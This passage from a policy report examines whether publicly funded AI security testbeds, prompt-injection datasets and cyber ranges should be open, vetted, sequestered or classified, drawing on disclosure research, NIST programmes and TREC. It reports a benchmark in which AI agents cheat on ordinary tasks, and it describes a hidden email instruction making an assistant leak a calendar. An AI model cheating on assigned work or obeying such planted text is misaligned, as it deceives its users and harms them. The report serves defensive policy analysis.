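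Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because developers choose whether to give them access. This dependence may limit what testers can test and discourage them from publishing criticism.

### A public measure from a private company

Companies sometimes publish independent tests at their own expense. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's staff write the tests and keep the questions private so they stay out of training data. The attacks come from public contests, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes since 2024. Anyone can reuse the charts and the data behind them, even commercially, if they credit Gray Swan.

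One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Each model was tested on 25 scenarios, and the average cheating rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 per cent but could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

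A model that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating, while Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts in 94.3 per cent of cases. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 17 per cent chance of success.

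Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, and Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its October contest. It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

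The results show no obvious favouritism towards clients, since a Google model came last for cheating. But a client that buys private tests may get useful practice for the public ones, even if Gray Swan never reveals a question. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the questions are private. Gray Swan could also stop publishing if the tracker no longer helped its business, and nobody else could continue the series without the private questions.

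## Do shared testbeds help defenders more than attackers?

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to protect its scores. Owners of attack datasets and simulators have another reason for secrecy, because criminals could use the material. But secrecy also keeps the material from defenders, so a public funder has to judge whether releasing it would help defenders more than attackers.

### What each side gains

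Suppose a public body releases the caterer's email along with the mock inbox and the scoring program. A company can then run the attack on its own email assistant to see whether the assistant leaks the calendar. The company can also compare rival products before buying one, and recheck old fixes after each update.

Attackers can also use a shared testbed to copy its emails, practice attacks on its inbox, and learn what defenders test for. If every test case arrives by email, an attacker may try a calendar invitation instead.

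Attackers can also use a cyber range to train a model, because the range scores attempts automatically, which is most of what a developer needs for training by trial and error. If a model breaks in on 2 of 100 attempts, the developer can train it on the records of those two, run another 100 and repeat. A model trained on one range may learn only that range's weaknesses, so a large and varied collection of ranges would be more useful for training, to attackers as well as defenders.

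### When publication favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for deciding whether publishing research will cause more misuse than it prevents. For attackers, they consider who would have discovered the knowledge anyway or got it from other attackers, and who can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A state-backed team might learn nothing from the caterer's email, and a complete beginner might not know how to adapt it.

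The form of the release affects who falls into that middle group. A paper that only explains an idea is most useful to attackers skilled enough to write the code themselves. A well-documented simulator of the same attacks may help more attackers, because less skilled ones can use its ready-to-run code.

Defenders, too, benefit from published knowledge only if they didn't already have it and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe add three further conditions: people have to work on a fix, an effective fix has to be possible, and it has to be cheap to distribute. Software flaws often meet all three. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, one building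 at a time.

Researchers often defend publication by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every researcher in a field could use it. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. That question especially suits a government funder, whose release rules may apply to dozens of projects.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they write mainly about people using AI to deceive other people, with fake news or cloned voices. A dataset of attacks on email assistants is closer to a list of software flaws, so their conclusion may be too pessimistic for such a dataset. They also leave out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science and public scrutiny of AI laboratories.

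### Two cases with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the fix. The two sides of the comparison are

gain = defenders × share who act in time × loss each avoids

harm = attackers × share who lacked the capability × damage each does

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same email assistant and 500 criminals want to attack it, 300 of whom already know a method that works. Each criminal who knows the method does £50,000 of damage a year if no company has protected itself, and this falls in proportion to the share of companies that have. If nobody publishes the method, no company acts, and the 300 criminals do £15 million of damage a year, or £1,500 per company.

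| | Quick fix | No quick fix |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that act in time | 80% | 5% |
| Gain to defenders | 10,000 × 0.80 × £1,500 = £12m | 10,000 × 0.05 × £1,500 = £0.75m |
| Damage done by each attacker | £10,000 | £47,500 |
| Harm from new attackers | 500 × 0.40 × £10,000 = £2m | 500 × 0.40 × £47,500 = £9.5m |
| Net effect of publishing | £10m better | £8.75m worse |

In the first case, the assistant's developer can block the method with an update. In the second, companies can protect themselves only by disconnecting the assistant from their email, and few are willing to do so.

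The example also produces a simple rule. Let s be the share of defenders who act in time, c the share of attackers who lacked the capability, and T the damage that all the attackers could do if they knew the method and nobody had protection (£25 million here). The gain is then (1 − c)Ts and the harm is cT(1 − s), so the net effect is

T(s − c)

Publication helps if the share of defenders who act in time is larger than the share of attackers who learn something new. With these numbers, the break-even point is 40 per cent.

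Real attackers may seek out the companies that have not protected themselves. Damage would then fall more slowly than the example assumes, and more defenders would have to act. The example also assumes that defenders learn of the method only from publication. If a private warning to the assistant's developer would have produced the same update, the £12 million should not be counted as a benefit of publication.

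### Evidence from software flaws

For about twenty years, economists have studied the effects of publishing software flaws. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. It counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws during nine periods of up to a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret at the time, and only 44 of the 328 attracted any attacks.

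In a simple before-and-after comparison, they estimated that publishing a flaw led to 0.74 more attacks per machine per day, and that patching a published flaw led to 0.48 fewer. But the table behind these estimates seems to contain a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the calculation treats the change as a rise. Correcting the error reduces the first estimate to about 0.25 and the second to roughly zero.

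Arora and colleagues put more trust in their regressions. In one, publication was associated with 0.11 more attacks a day and a patch with a further 0.17. In another, which accounted for the time since publication and patching, patching an already published flaw reduced attacks. The study is therefore modest evidence that publication attracts attackers, and leaves the effect of patches unclear. Honeypots also record only attempted attacks, which do no damage to a company that has already installed the patch.

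Attackers can also learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a vulnerability was published when there was no patch, and after 16 days when a patch came with the announcement. Attackers may have studied the patches to find the flaws they repaired. A published filter for hostile emails could similarly help attackers by showing them which wordings to avoid.

A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws announced to everybody at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Its authors, Ransbotham and Mitra, write in the LSE Business Review that they used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner but also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. They infer that companies had put protections in place faster, so attackers moved on to other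 flaws. The acceleration was greater when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because security staff were too busy to deal with them all.

Publishing a flaw also puts pressure on the software company to fix it, and a discoverer who promises permanent secrecy gives up that pressure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* estimates that disclosure makes a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

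*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reviews other measurements, some of which suggest that secrecy often fails. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and used in real attacks. Attackers had exploited 97 of them before a patch was available (these are called "zero-days"). But Bilge and Dumitras also found that the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. A few attackers may know about a flaw for months, and many more start exploiting it when it becomes public.

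Defenders have little time once that happens. Charrier and Weiner put the average time to exploit a flaw at five days. But their sample contained only flaws that attackers used, and most published flaws seem to attract much less interest. Householder and colleagues found public exploit code, a working demonstration of how to use a flaw, for only about 4 per cent of 75,807 catalogued flaws. Even that code is a poor guide to attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that attackers leave much of it unused, and that many attacks rely on unpublished code. The number of attacks in a public dataset is therefore a poor measure of the harm its release would do.

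### Why AI weaknesses may be harder to patch

These studies cover ordinary software, where a programmer can often find and correct the faulty lines. Prompt injection works because language models do not reliably separate instructions from other text, and there are no particular lines a programmer can correct to fix that. Developers can train a model to resist the caterer's hidden sentence, but an attacker can reword the sentence. Developers may therefore be able to block one wording of a published attack quickly without having a quick fix for the underlying weakness.

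A fix can be easier to distribute than with ordinary software if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can add a filter once and protect every customer that day. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot withdraw the copies or update the safeguards on all of them, as AISI points out. A published jailbreak for such a model may keep working for as long as people use those copies.

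Criminals who use AI to deceive people may be exploiting a useful habit. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case where criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Staff could stop trusting familiar voices, but that would make ordinary work harder. Software that detects fake voices might help, though a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms.

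Publishing a detector can also help the people it is supposed to catch. Grover is a model that writes fake news. When its developers used a detector to screen out the most obvious fakes, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. An attacker with a free copy of an email detector could do the same and send only the emails it misses.

Withholding code also hurts defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined research on attacks against language-processing systems and found that 36 per cent of the sampled papers had no usable public code. To test a product against one of those attacks, a defender must first rebuild the attack from its description, and a capable attacker may do so sooner. The paper raises this possibility but does not measure how often it happens.

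### How long can withholding help?

Keeping an attack secret protects people only until attackers discover it for themselves, and AI models are making discovery easier. AISI's comparison of open-weight models with the leading closed ones gives a rough idea of how long discovery might take.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as leading models from four months earlier. It matched a model released almost seven months earlier on AISI's cyber ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged leading ones by six to ten months.

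If a leading model can find an attack today, secrecy might therefore keep it from people who rely on open-weight models for about four to seven months. Secrecy would not stop attackers who have their own experts or can already misuse a leading model. The delay could be longer for an attack that takes the skill of Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, because AISI does not know whether open-weight models will match their sudden improvement as quickly. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

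Low prices may shorten the delay further. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Johnson (2026) reports research by the security company XBOW, which found that cheaper models can overtake expensive ones by making more attempts. XBOW's head of AI said that half a year earlier, an open-source model would have got lost on a long and complex task. According to AISI's figures, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs with the money for one Opus run.

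But more attempts may not be enough to complete a long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, and GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of 32. Cheap models seem a greater threat to secrets that an attacker can uncover in a few steps.

A delay of four to seven months would be long enough to repair most software, but it helps only if someone uses the time to work on a fix. If an AI developer does not expect to find one, secrecy may only postpone the harm. Meanwhile, companies using its product would not know to limit what the assistant can do.

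### Release now, later or not at all

AI researchers had an early version of this argument in 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. It held back the larger versions at first because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from software security.

Grover's developers, at the University of Washington, published the code for building their fake-news model. They argued that malicious people could easily build their own, and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of its model, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness, because researchers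 needed the tools to guard against misuse.

Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that it was futile for OpenAI to withhold the model. They showed that a determined attacker with similar skills could have done the same. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power. One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay, because software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

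Different parts of a testbed call for different release decisions. A mock inbox with old attacks that most products already resist is a good candidate for open release, because attackers would learn little from it and buyers could use it to check for careless suppliers. Delaying release makes sense for a new attack while a developer is working on a fix. Restricting access is easiest to justify when few attackers know a method and no fix is available, as long as the owner tells the people who could work on one.

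Cyber ranges are harder to judge, because one built from well-known flaws reveals no new weaknesses but still gives attackers somewhere to rehearse and train models. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can make a release favour defence by putting extra work into defensive tools and guidance. For a range, that could mean withholding the network itself but publishing the logs of past attacks, which defenders can use to train detectors.

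### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

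A fix therefore exists, but adopting it will take time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their systems to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Few attackers are likely to have the methods already. By the rule from the invented example, publishing the methods now would be a mistake, because s is low and c is high. The government and the companies have published the warning and the remedy but kept the methods secret.

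*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing down the research itself. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, does support careful disclosure of discoveries and closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and researchers. But people trust modern encryption because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country could contain new mathematics. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on them.

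VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some US intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' research, even if it is never published, and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. He writes that the laboratories have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. On this view, careful disclosure is not enough, because each new result adds to what a thief could take.

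Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. The agency is considering a rule that would require security clearances for sensitive work, and another that would give it the first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

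The value of a pause depends on how far behind those companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a long pause could use up most of the lead American companies have for finding weaknesses first. But the officials' fear of theft would also apply to a public testbed that stored unpublished attacks. Its funder would have to pay for strong security from the start or leave those attacks out.

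## Who should have access to which parts?

A public funder can offer a testbed as an open download, share it only with vetted users, keep it with a tester who runs other people's systems on it (a sequestered test), or classify it. Different parts of a testbed can have different access rules. For the email assistant, the funder might publish the mock inbox, share recent attacks only with vetted researchers, and keep this year's test emails to itself.

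| Arrangement | Who can use it | What can leak | Can outsiders check the results? | Main running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Everything, immediately | Yes, by repeating the test | Hosting and repairs |
| Vetted users | Approved people and organisations | Everything, if one user lets a copy escape | Other approved users can | Checking applicants and enforcing agreements |
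| Sequestered test | Anyone whose system the tester accepts | Hints from the scores | Only the published method | Staff and computing for every run |
| Classified test | Officials with clearance and the developers who take part | Little, unless someone steals it | Almost nobody outside government | Cleared staff and secure facilities |

Vetting works best when few people need the material or when it has to stay secret only briefly. Suppose each user has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of leaking a copy. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10 per cent with 10 users and about 63 per cent with 100. If those 100 users had to keep a new attack secret only for the month a developer needs to fix the flaw it exploits, the chance of a leak would be about 8 per cent. The US IMPACT data service vetted researchers to share cybersecurity data with them.

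Users who download an open benchmark pay for their own runs, but a tester that keeps the benchmark sequestered pays for every run unless it charges fees. In the earlier hypothetical AgentDojo example, testing one model thoroughly cost $9,490. At that rate, testing 50 models would cost about $475,000.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of sequestered tests. Its first tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it is a model for security testing and not yet an instance of it. The quantum task uses measurements of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. A test runs as follows:

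1. A data provider offers NIST a dataset that nobody else can get, with a task to perform on it. In return, NIST measures how well leading models do the task, which saves the provider from building its own testing system.
2. NIST publishes a specification of the data, the task and the scoring rule. The quantum-dot specification, which NIST (2026) issued in May, describes 641 images. An algorithm labelled them, and four experts checked the labels by eye.
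3. A developer signs a participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive.
4. NIST gives the model each image with the same prompt. The model replies with three probabilities: that the image shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot.
5. NIST compares these probabilities with the labels and calculates a score and its margin of error.
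6. NIST publishes the score on a leaderboard. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that it names the organisation that submitted the model.

The score for the quantum-dot test is the mean squared error:

C = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (oᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ)² / 3

Here n is the number of images, oᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to state j for image i, and lᵢⱼ is the correct value. If an image shows a double dot and the model outputs probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, that image contributes (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.05. A perfect score is zero.

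Because NIST publishes the scoring formula, outsiders can learn something from a score without seeing the images. In August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single example model, which scored 0.27 on quantum dots (lower is better), with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.30. A model that ignored the images and always answered one third for each state would score 0.22 at worst. On the genomics test, the example model had an average error rate of 56 per cent, compared with about 50 for tossing a coin, so it did worse than guessing on both tasks. But outsiders cannot check the labels, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a page of answers for participants, warns against assuming that a good score will carry over to other data.

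### Adapting it to security

AITE could help with the shortage of harmless data. A hospital could give NIST 30,000 ordinary emails, NIST could mix in hostile ones, and companies could submit their detectors. The hospital would learn which detector raised the fewest false alarms on its own kind of mail, without publishing any of it. It would first want to ask how secure the emails would be. NIST says it will protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material, but its road map lists adequate security for such data as an aim for the finished programme.

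NIST would have to run the detectors on its own machines to keep the emails secret, because a developer could save any email that reached the developer's servers. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* has participants submit their systems in containers (self-contained software packages) and restricts the containers' network access. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024), a plan for a video-analysis contest, describes a cheaper arrangement. Participants download the test videos, run their systems on their own hardware and send in the output for scoring. NIST could reuse the videos in several contests from 2022 to 2024 because participants did not have the answers. This arrangement would not work for prompt injection, because a developer who has the hostile emails can train on them without any answers.

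Testing a whole email assistant would take more than AITE currently offers. Each quantum-dot trial consists of one image and one reply, while a test of an assistant needs a mock inbox, working tools and repeated attempts by attackers who adapt. The companies that volunteer may also be unrepresentative, because a company that expects a bad score has little reason to enter a test that will publish its name.

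### The classified route

The US government's own tests of AI hacking skill are much less open. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies, including the NSA, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

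The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for testing before release. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The agencies met the deadline, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), but the White House has not published the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings or heard about them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. According to Axios' *Scoop*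 (2026), the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them.

Trump's AI framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials can still download and test such models after release, but by then attackers can download them too.

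The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will get. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models are already going through the review. The government sent 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

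Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the grounds as national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, business confidentiality, and the privileges that protect legal advice and internal deliberation. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds.

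The government had to provide an index of the withheld records. It lists the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, and 28 other records that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest of those 28 is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before the date on the framework.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the test tasks than for the rules of the review. A developer could train on the tasks, and an attacker might learn from them. The rules cover who can take part, how officials protect a model and what happens to the results, and publishing most of that would give an attacker little help. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations from the left and right similarly ask the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accept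 that it may withhold sensitive portions. A developer who knew the exact threshold could keep a model just below it to avoid review, but the review is voluntary, so the developer can already decline.

### Would outside assessors help?

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that outside assessment would take extra time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work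 under government contracts.

The centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government, which would pay them. They could still find technical faults, such as the misconfiguration in AISI's Zero Energy range. But if their findings were classified, a hospital or a foreign government couldn't rely on them. The centres would need to publish at least a summary of what they checked, how many faults they found and whether any changed a decision.

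### Open methods, old items

Secrecy protects a test, but it shuts out many defenders and prevents other researchers from repeating the work. One compromise is to publish the scoring program, the mock inbox and retired test emails, and withhold only the current ones. If the test has 200 emails and the funder replaces 50 every three months, each email stays secret for a year before researchers can check its label and rerun old tests. The funder has to pay for 200 new emails a year.

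Old emails also help reveal contamination. Suppose a new model resists 95 per cent of the published emails but only 80 per cent of the secret ones. The secret emails may be harder, so the tester also tries an older model, trained before any of the emails were published. If that model resists 75 per cent of the published set and 70 per cent of the secret set, the difference in difficulty explains about 5 points of the new model's 15-point gap, and contamination may explain the other 10.

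One weakness of this compromise is that researchers may find a mistake only a year later, after buyers have relied on the score. The funder could reduce this risk by letting a few outside experts inspect the current emails under a confidentiality agreement. At the rate assumed above, five experts would add only about a 5 per cent chance of a leak each year.

Old attacks can also remain dangerous, and many of the LLMail-Inject emails still worked on GPT-5. A tester should therefore try each old email on current products before publishing it, and give developers time to respond if it still works.

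Old items from tests of AI's hacking ability are harder to release. A task built on an unpublished software flaw has to stay secret until users have installed a patch, which could take much longer than a year. A retired cyber range would still be useful for training an attacking model. The funder could instead publish the scoring rules, selected logs and the faults it had found in the tests, and let outside experts examine the range on the funder's own machines.

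### Who decides who gets in?

Whoever controls access can affect competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials previewed the US framework to selected companies and largely left out open-source developers. Semafor reports that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its discussions. A small company that hopes to build a leading closed model needs to know the threshold for review, although its exclusion may not matter at first because it has nothing to submit. A small security company may want early access as a trusted partner so that it can protect its customers.

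There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. NIST already publishes the entry rules for its GenAI contests, which are open to anyone who accepts the participation agreement and has the right to use the algorithms they submit. A tester can use such simple rules when it never releases the test data. If users receive copies of the attacks, the funder also needs to check who they are, why they want the attacks and how they will store them. It should set a deadline for decisions, allow appeals and exclude applicants' competitors from deciding.

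Even fair rules can exclude small organisations. In the earlier example, 30 charities and small firms each valued an attack dataset at £10,000. If the funder gave the dataset away but required each recipient to pay for a £20,000 security audit, none of them would apply. They might accept a login to the funder's machines, where they could run tests but not copy the data. The funder would then pay for security once, instead of every user paying separately.

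Countries without an evaluation institute have less choice. US allies outside the process have to guess how the American framework works, and it is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A sequestered test is more useful to these countries because a bank in Nairobi, for example, could supply Swahili emails and get results for several leading products without building a laboratory. AITE's rules seem to allow this, since NIST invites anyone who accepts them to take part, but for now NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests.

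A country that relies on another government's tests can also lose access to information about them. In May the US Commerce Department removed from its website the details of its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Several smaller countries could instead jointly fund a tester whose founding agreement specifies which results it must publish and how it decides who can use it.

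## What did earlier publicly funded test infrastructure achieve?

Governments have paid for shared tests in computing for more than thirty years, with mixed results. The best-documented success is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST set up in 1992 for people who build search systems. A few years later DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for similar tests of intrusion detection systems, which spot attackers on a network. The tests produced a free dataset that many researchers relied on too heavily and for too long.

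### TREC and the missing test collections

By the 1980s academics had statistical methods for ranking documents by how well they matched a query, but search companies were slow to adopt them. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how DIALOG, a commercial search service, turned down one leading researcher's methods because nobody had tried them on large collections. The largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. A few researchers had larger private collections, but nobody else could check their results. Two computer scientists in Britain had proposed a large shared collection in 1975 but never got funding for it.

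DARPA eventually paid NIST to build a document collection for a DARPA research programme. Donna Harman, who led the work at NIST, persuaded DARPA to let outsiders use it too, and to fund a workshop where they could compare results. The collection had about 750,000 documents, including news articles, government documents and research abstracts.

A test collection also needs queries, and judgements of which documents answer them. The judgements are the hard part, because checking every document against 50 queries would take 37.5 million of them. TREC instead used pooling, which dates from the 1975 proposal. Each participant's system returns a ranked list for each query, NIST pools the documents near the top of the lists, and human assessors read only those. If 25 systems each contribute their top 100, the assessors make at most 125,000 judgements, which is at least 300 times fewer.

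Pooling counts a relevant document as irrelevant if no system ranks it highly, so the pool needs results from many different systems. Voorhees, in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*, argues that no single organisation could build an equally good test set, because its own bias would affect the set.

Each year NIST released the documents in spring and the queries a few months later, and participants had until August to submit their results. They met in November to discuss what had worked and what had failed. Outsiders could get the test materials and papers afterwards. Soboroff writes in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* that having many users made faults in the data easier to find, and that each year's lessons went into the next year's dataset. The number of participating groups grew from 25 in 1992 to 117 in 2005.

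Search systems improved quickly. Voorhees shows that SMART, a system from Cornell University, roughly doubled its scores in TREC's first six years. Researchers measured this by running each year's version on the same test collections. Some of the improvement would presumably have happened without TREC, but it is hard to tell how much.

### Where the $3.35 to $5.07 comes from

NIST commissioned RTI International, a research institute, to estimate what TREC had been worth. From 1991 to 2009 the programme cost about $29 million in 2009 prices, or $1.5 million a year, and American participants spent nearly $1 million more attending workshops. (One passage in the RTI study gives $41.7 million, but its yearly figures add up to $29.0 million, the figure also given in Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), *Information about Information*.) The $29 million is probably a little too low, because the study records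 no government money for 1997, when 51 groups took part.

The benefits were much harder to estimate. Rowe and colleagues considered asking researchers what they would have spent without TREC, but many could not say, because they would have worked on something else. So the survey used a bidding game. It asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to the respondent's organisation, then raised the amount after a "yes" and lowered it after a "no". The amount was

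Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the yearly fee for joining a data-sharing consortium, which the study put at $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. N is the number of people working on search, R is the share of them the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of each person, about $146,000. X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. P started at 50 per cent and changed with each answer.

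A respondent who could speak for all ten search researchers at a company that had used TREC for five years would first be asked whether TREC had contributed at least $4.7 million. A "yes" would raise the figure to $6.1 million, and a "no" would lower it to $2.8 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the opening figure can influence respondents' final answers, but they chose this method partly because they did not know how many people would respond.

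The estimates are based on 93 of the 404 responses received, those from people who said they worked for American organisations. The lower estimate counts only the benefits those organisations reported. The higher one assumes that organisations that did not respond gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did.

| | Respondents only | Scaled up to the whole field |
|---|---|---|
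| Total benefits, 1992–2009 | $105 million | $153 million |
| Benefits after discounting | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs after discounting | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Discounting reduces later sums by 7 per cent a year, because a funder in 1991 valued a dollar in 2009 less than a dollar in hand.

The lower figure is safer. RTI advertised the survey partly through TREC's own mailing list, and 83 per cent of the American respondents had attended a workshop. People who had found TREC useless had little reason to reply, so the organisations that did not respond probably gained less than those that did.

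Even the lower figure rests on a few people's guesses. Only 28 respondents worked for companies, which accounted for 86 per cent of the reported benefits. The companies' yearly total rises from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that one or two large answers account for much of the increase. Still, respondents would have to have overstated the benefits more than threefold for TREC's costs to have exceeded them. Filling the gap in the 1997 costs with the average of 1996 and 1998 would lower the ratio of benefits to costs only from 3.35 to about 3.1.

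### A world without TREC

The RTI study compares TREC with a scenario in which no government ever set up anything like it. Rowe and colleagues accept that another agency might eventually have done so, but they found no sign that anyone was working on it in the early 1990s. The failed proposal of 1975 also suggests that a good idea could go unfunded for a long time.

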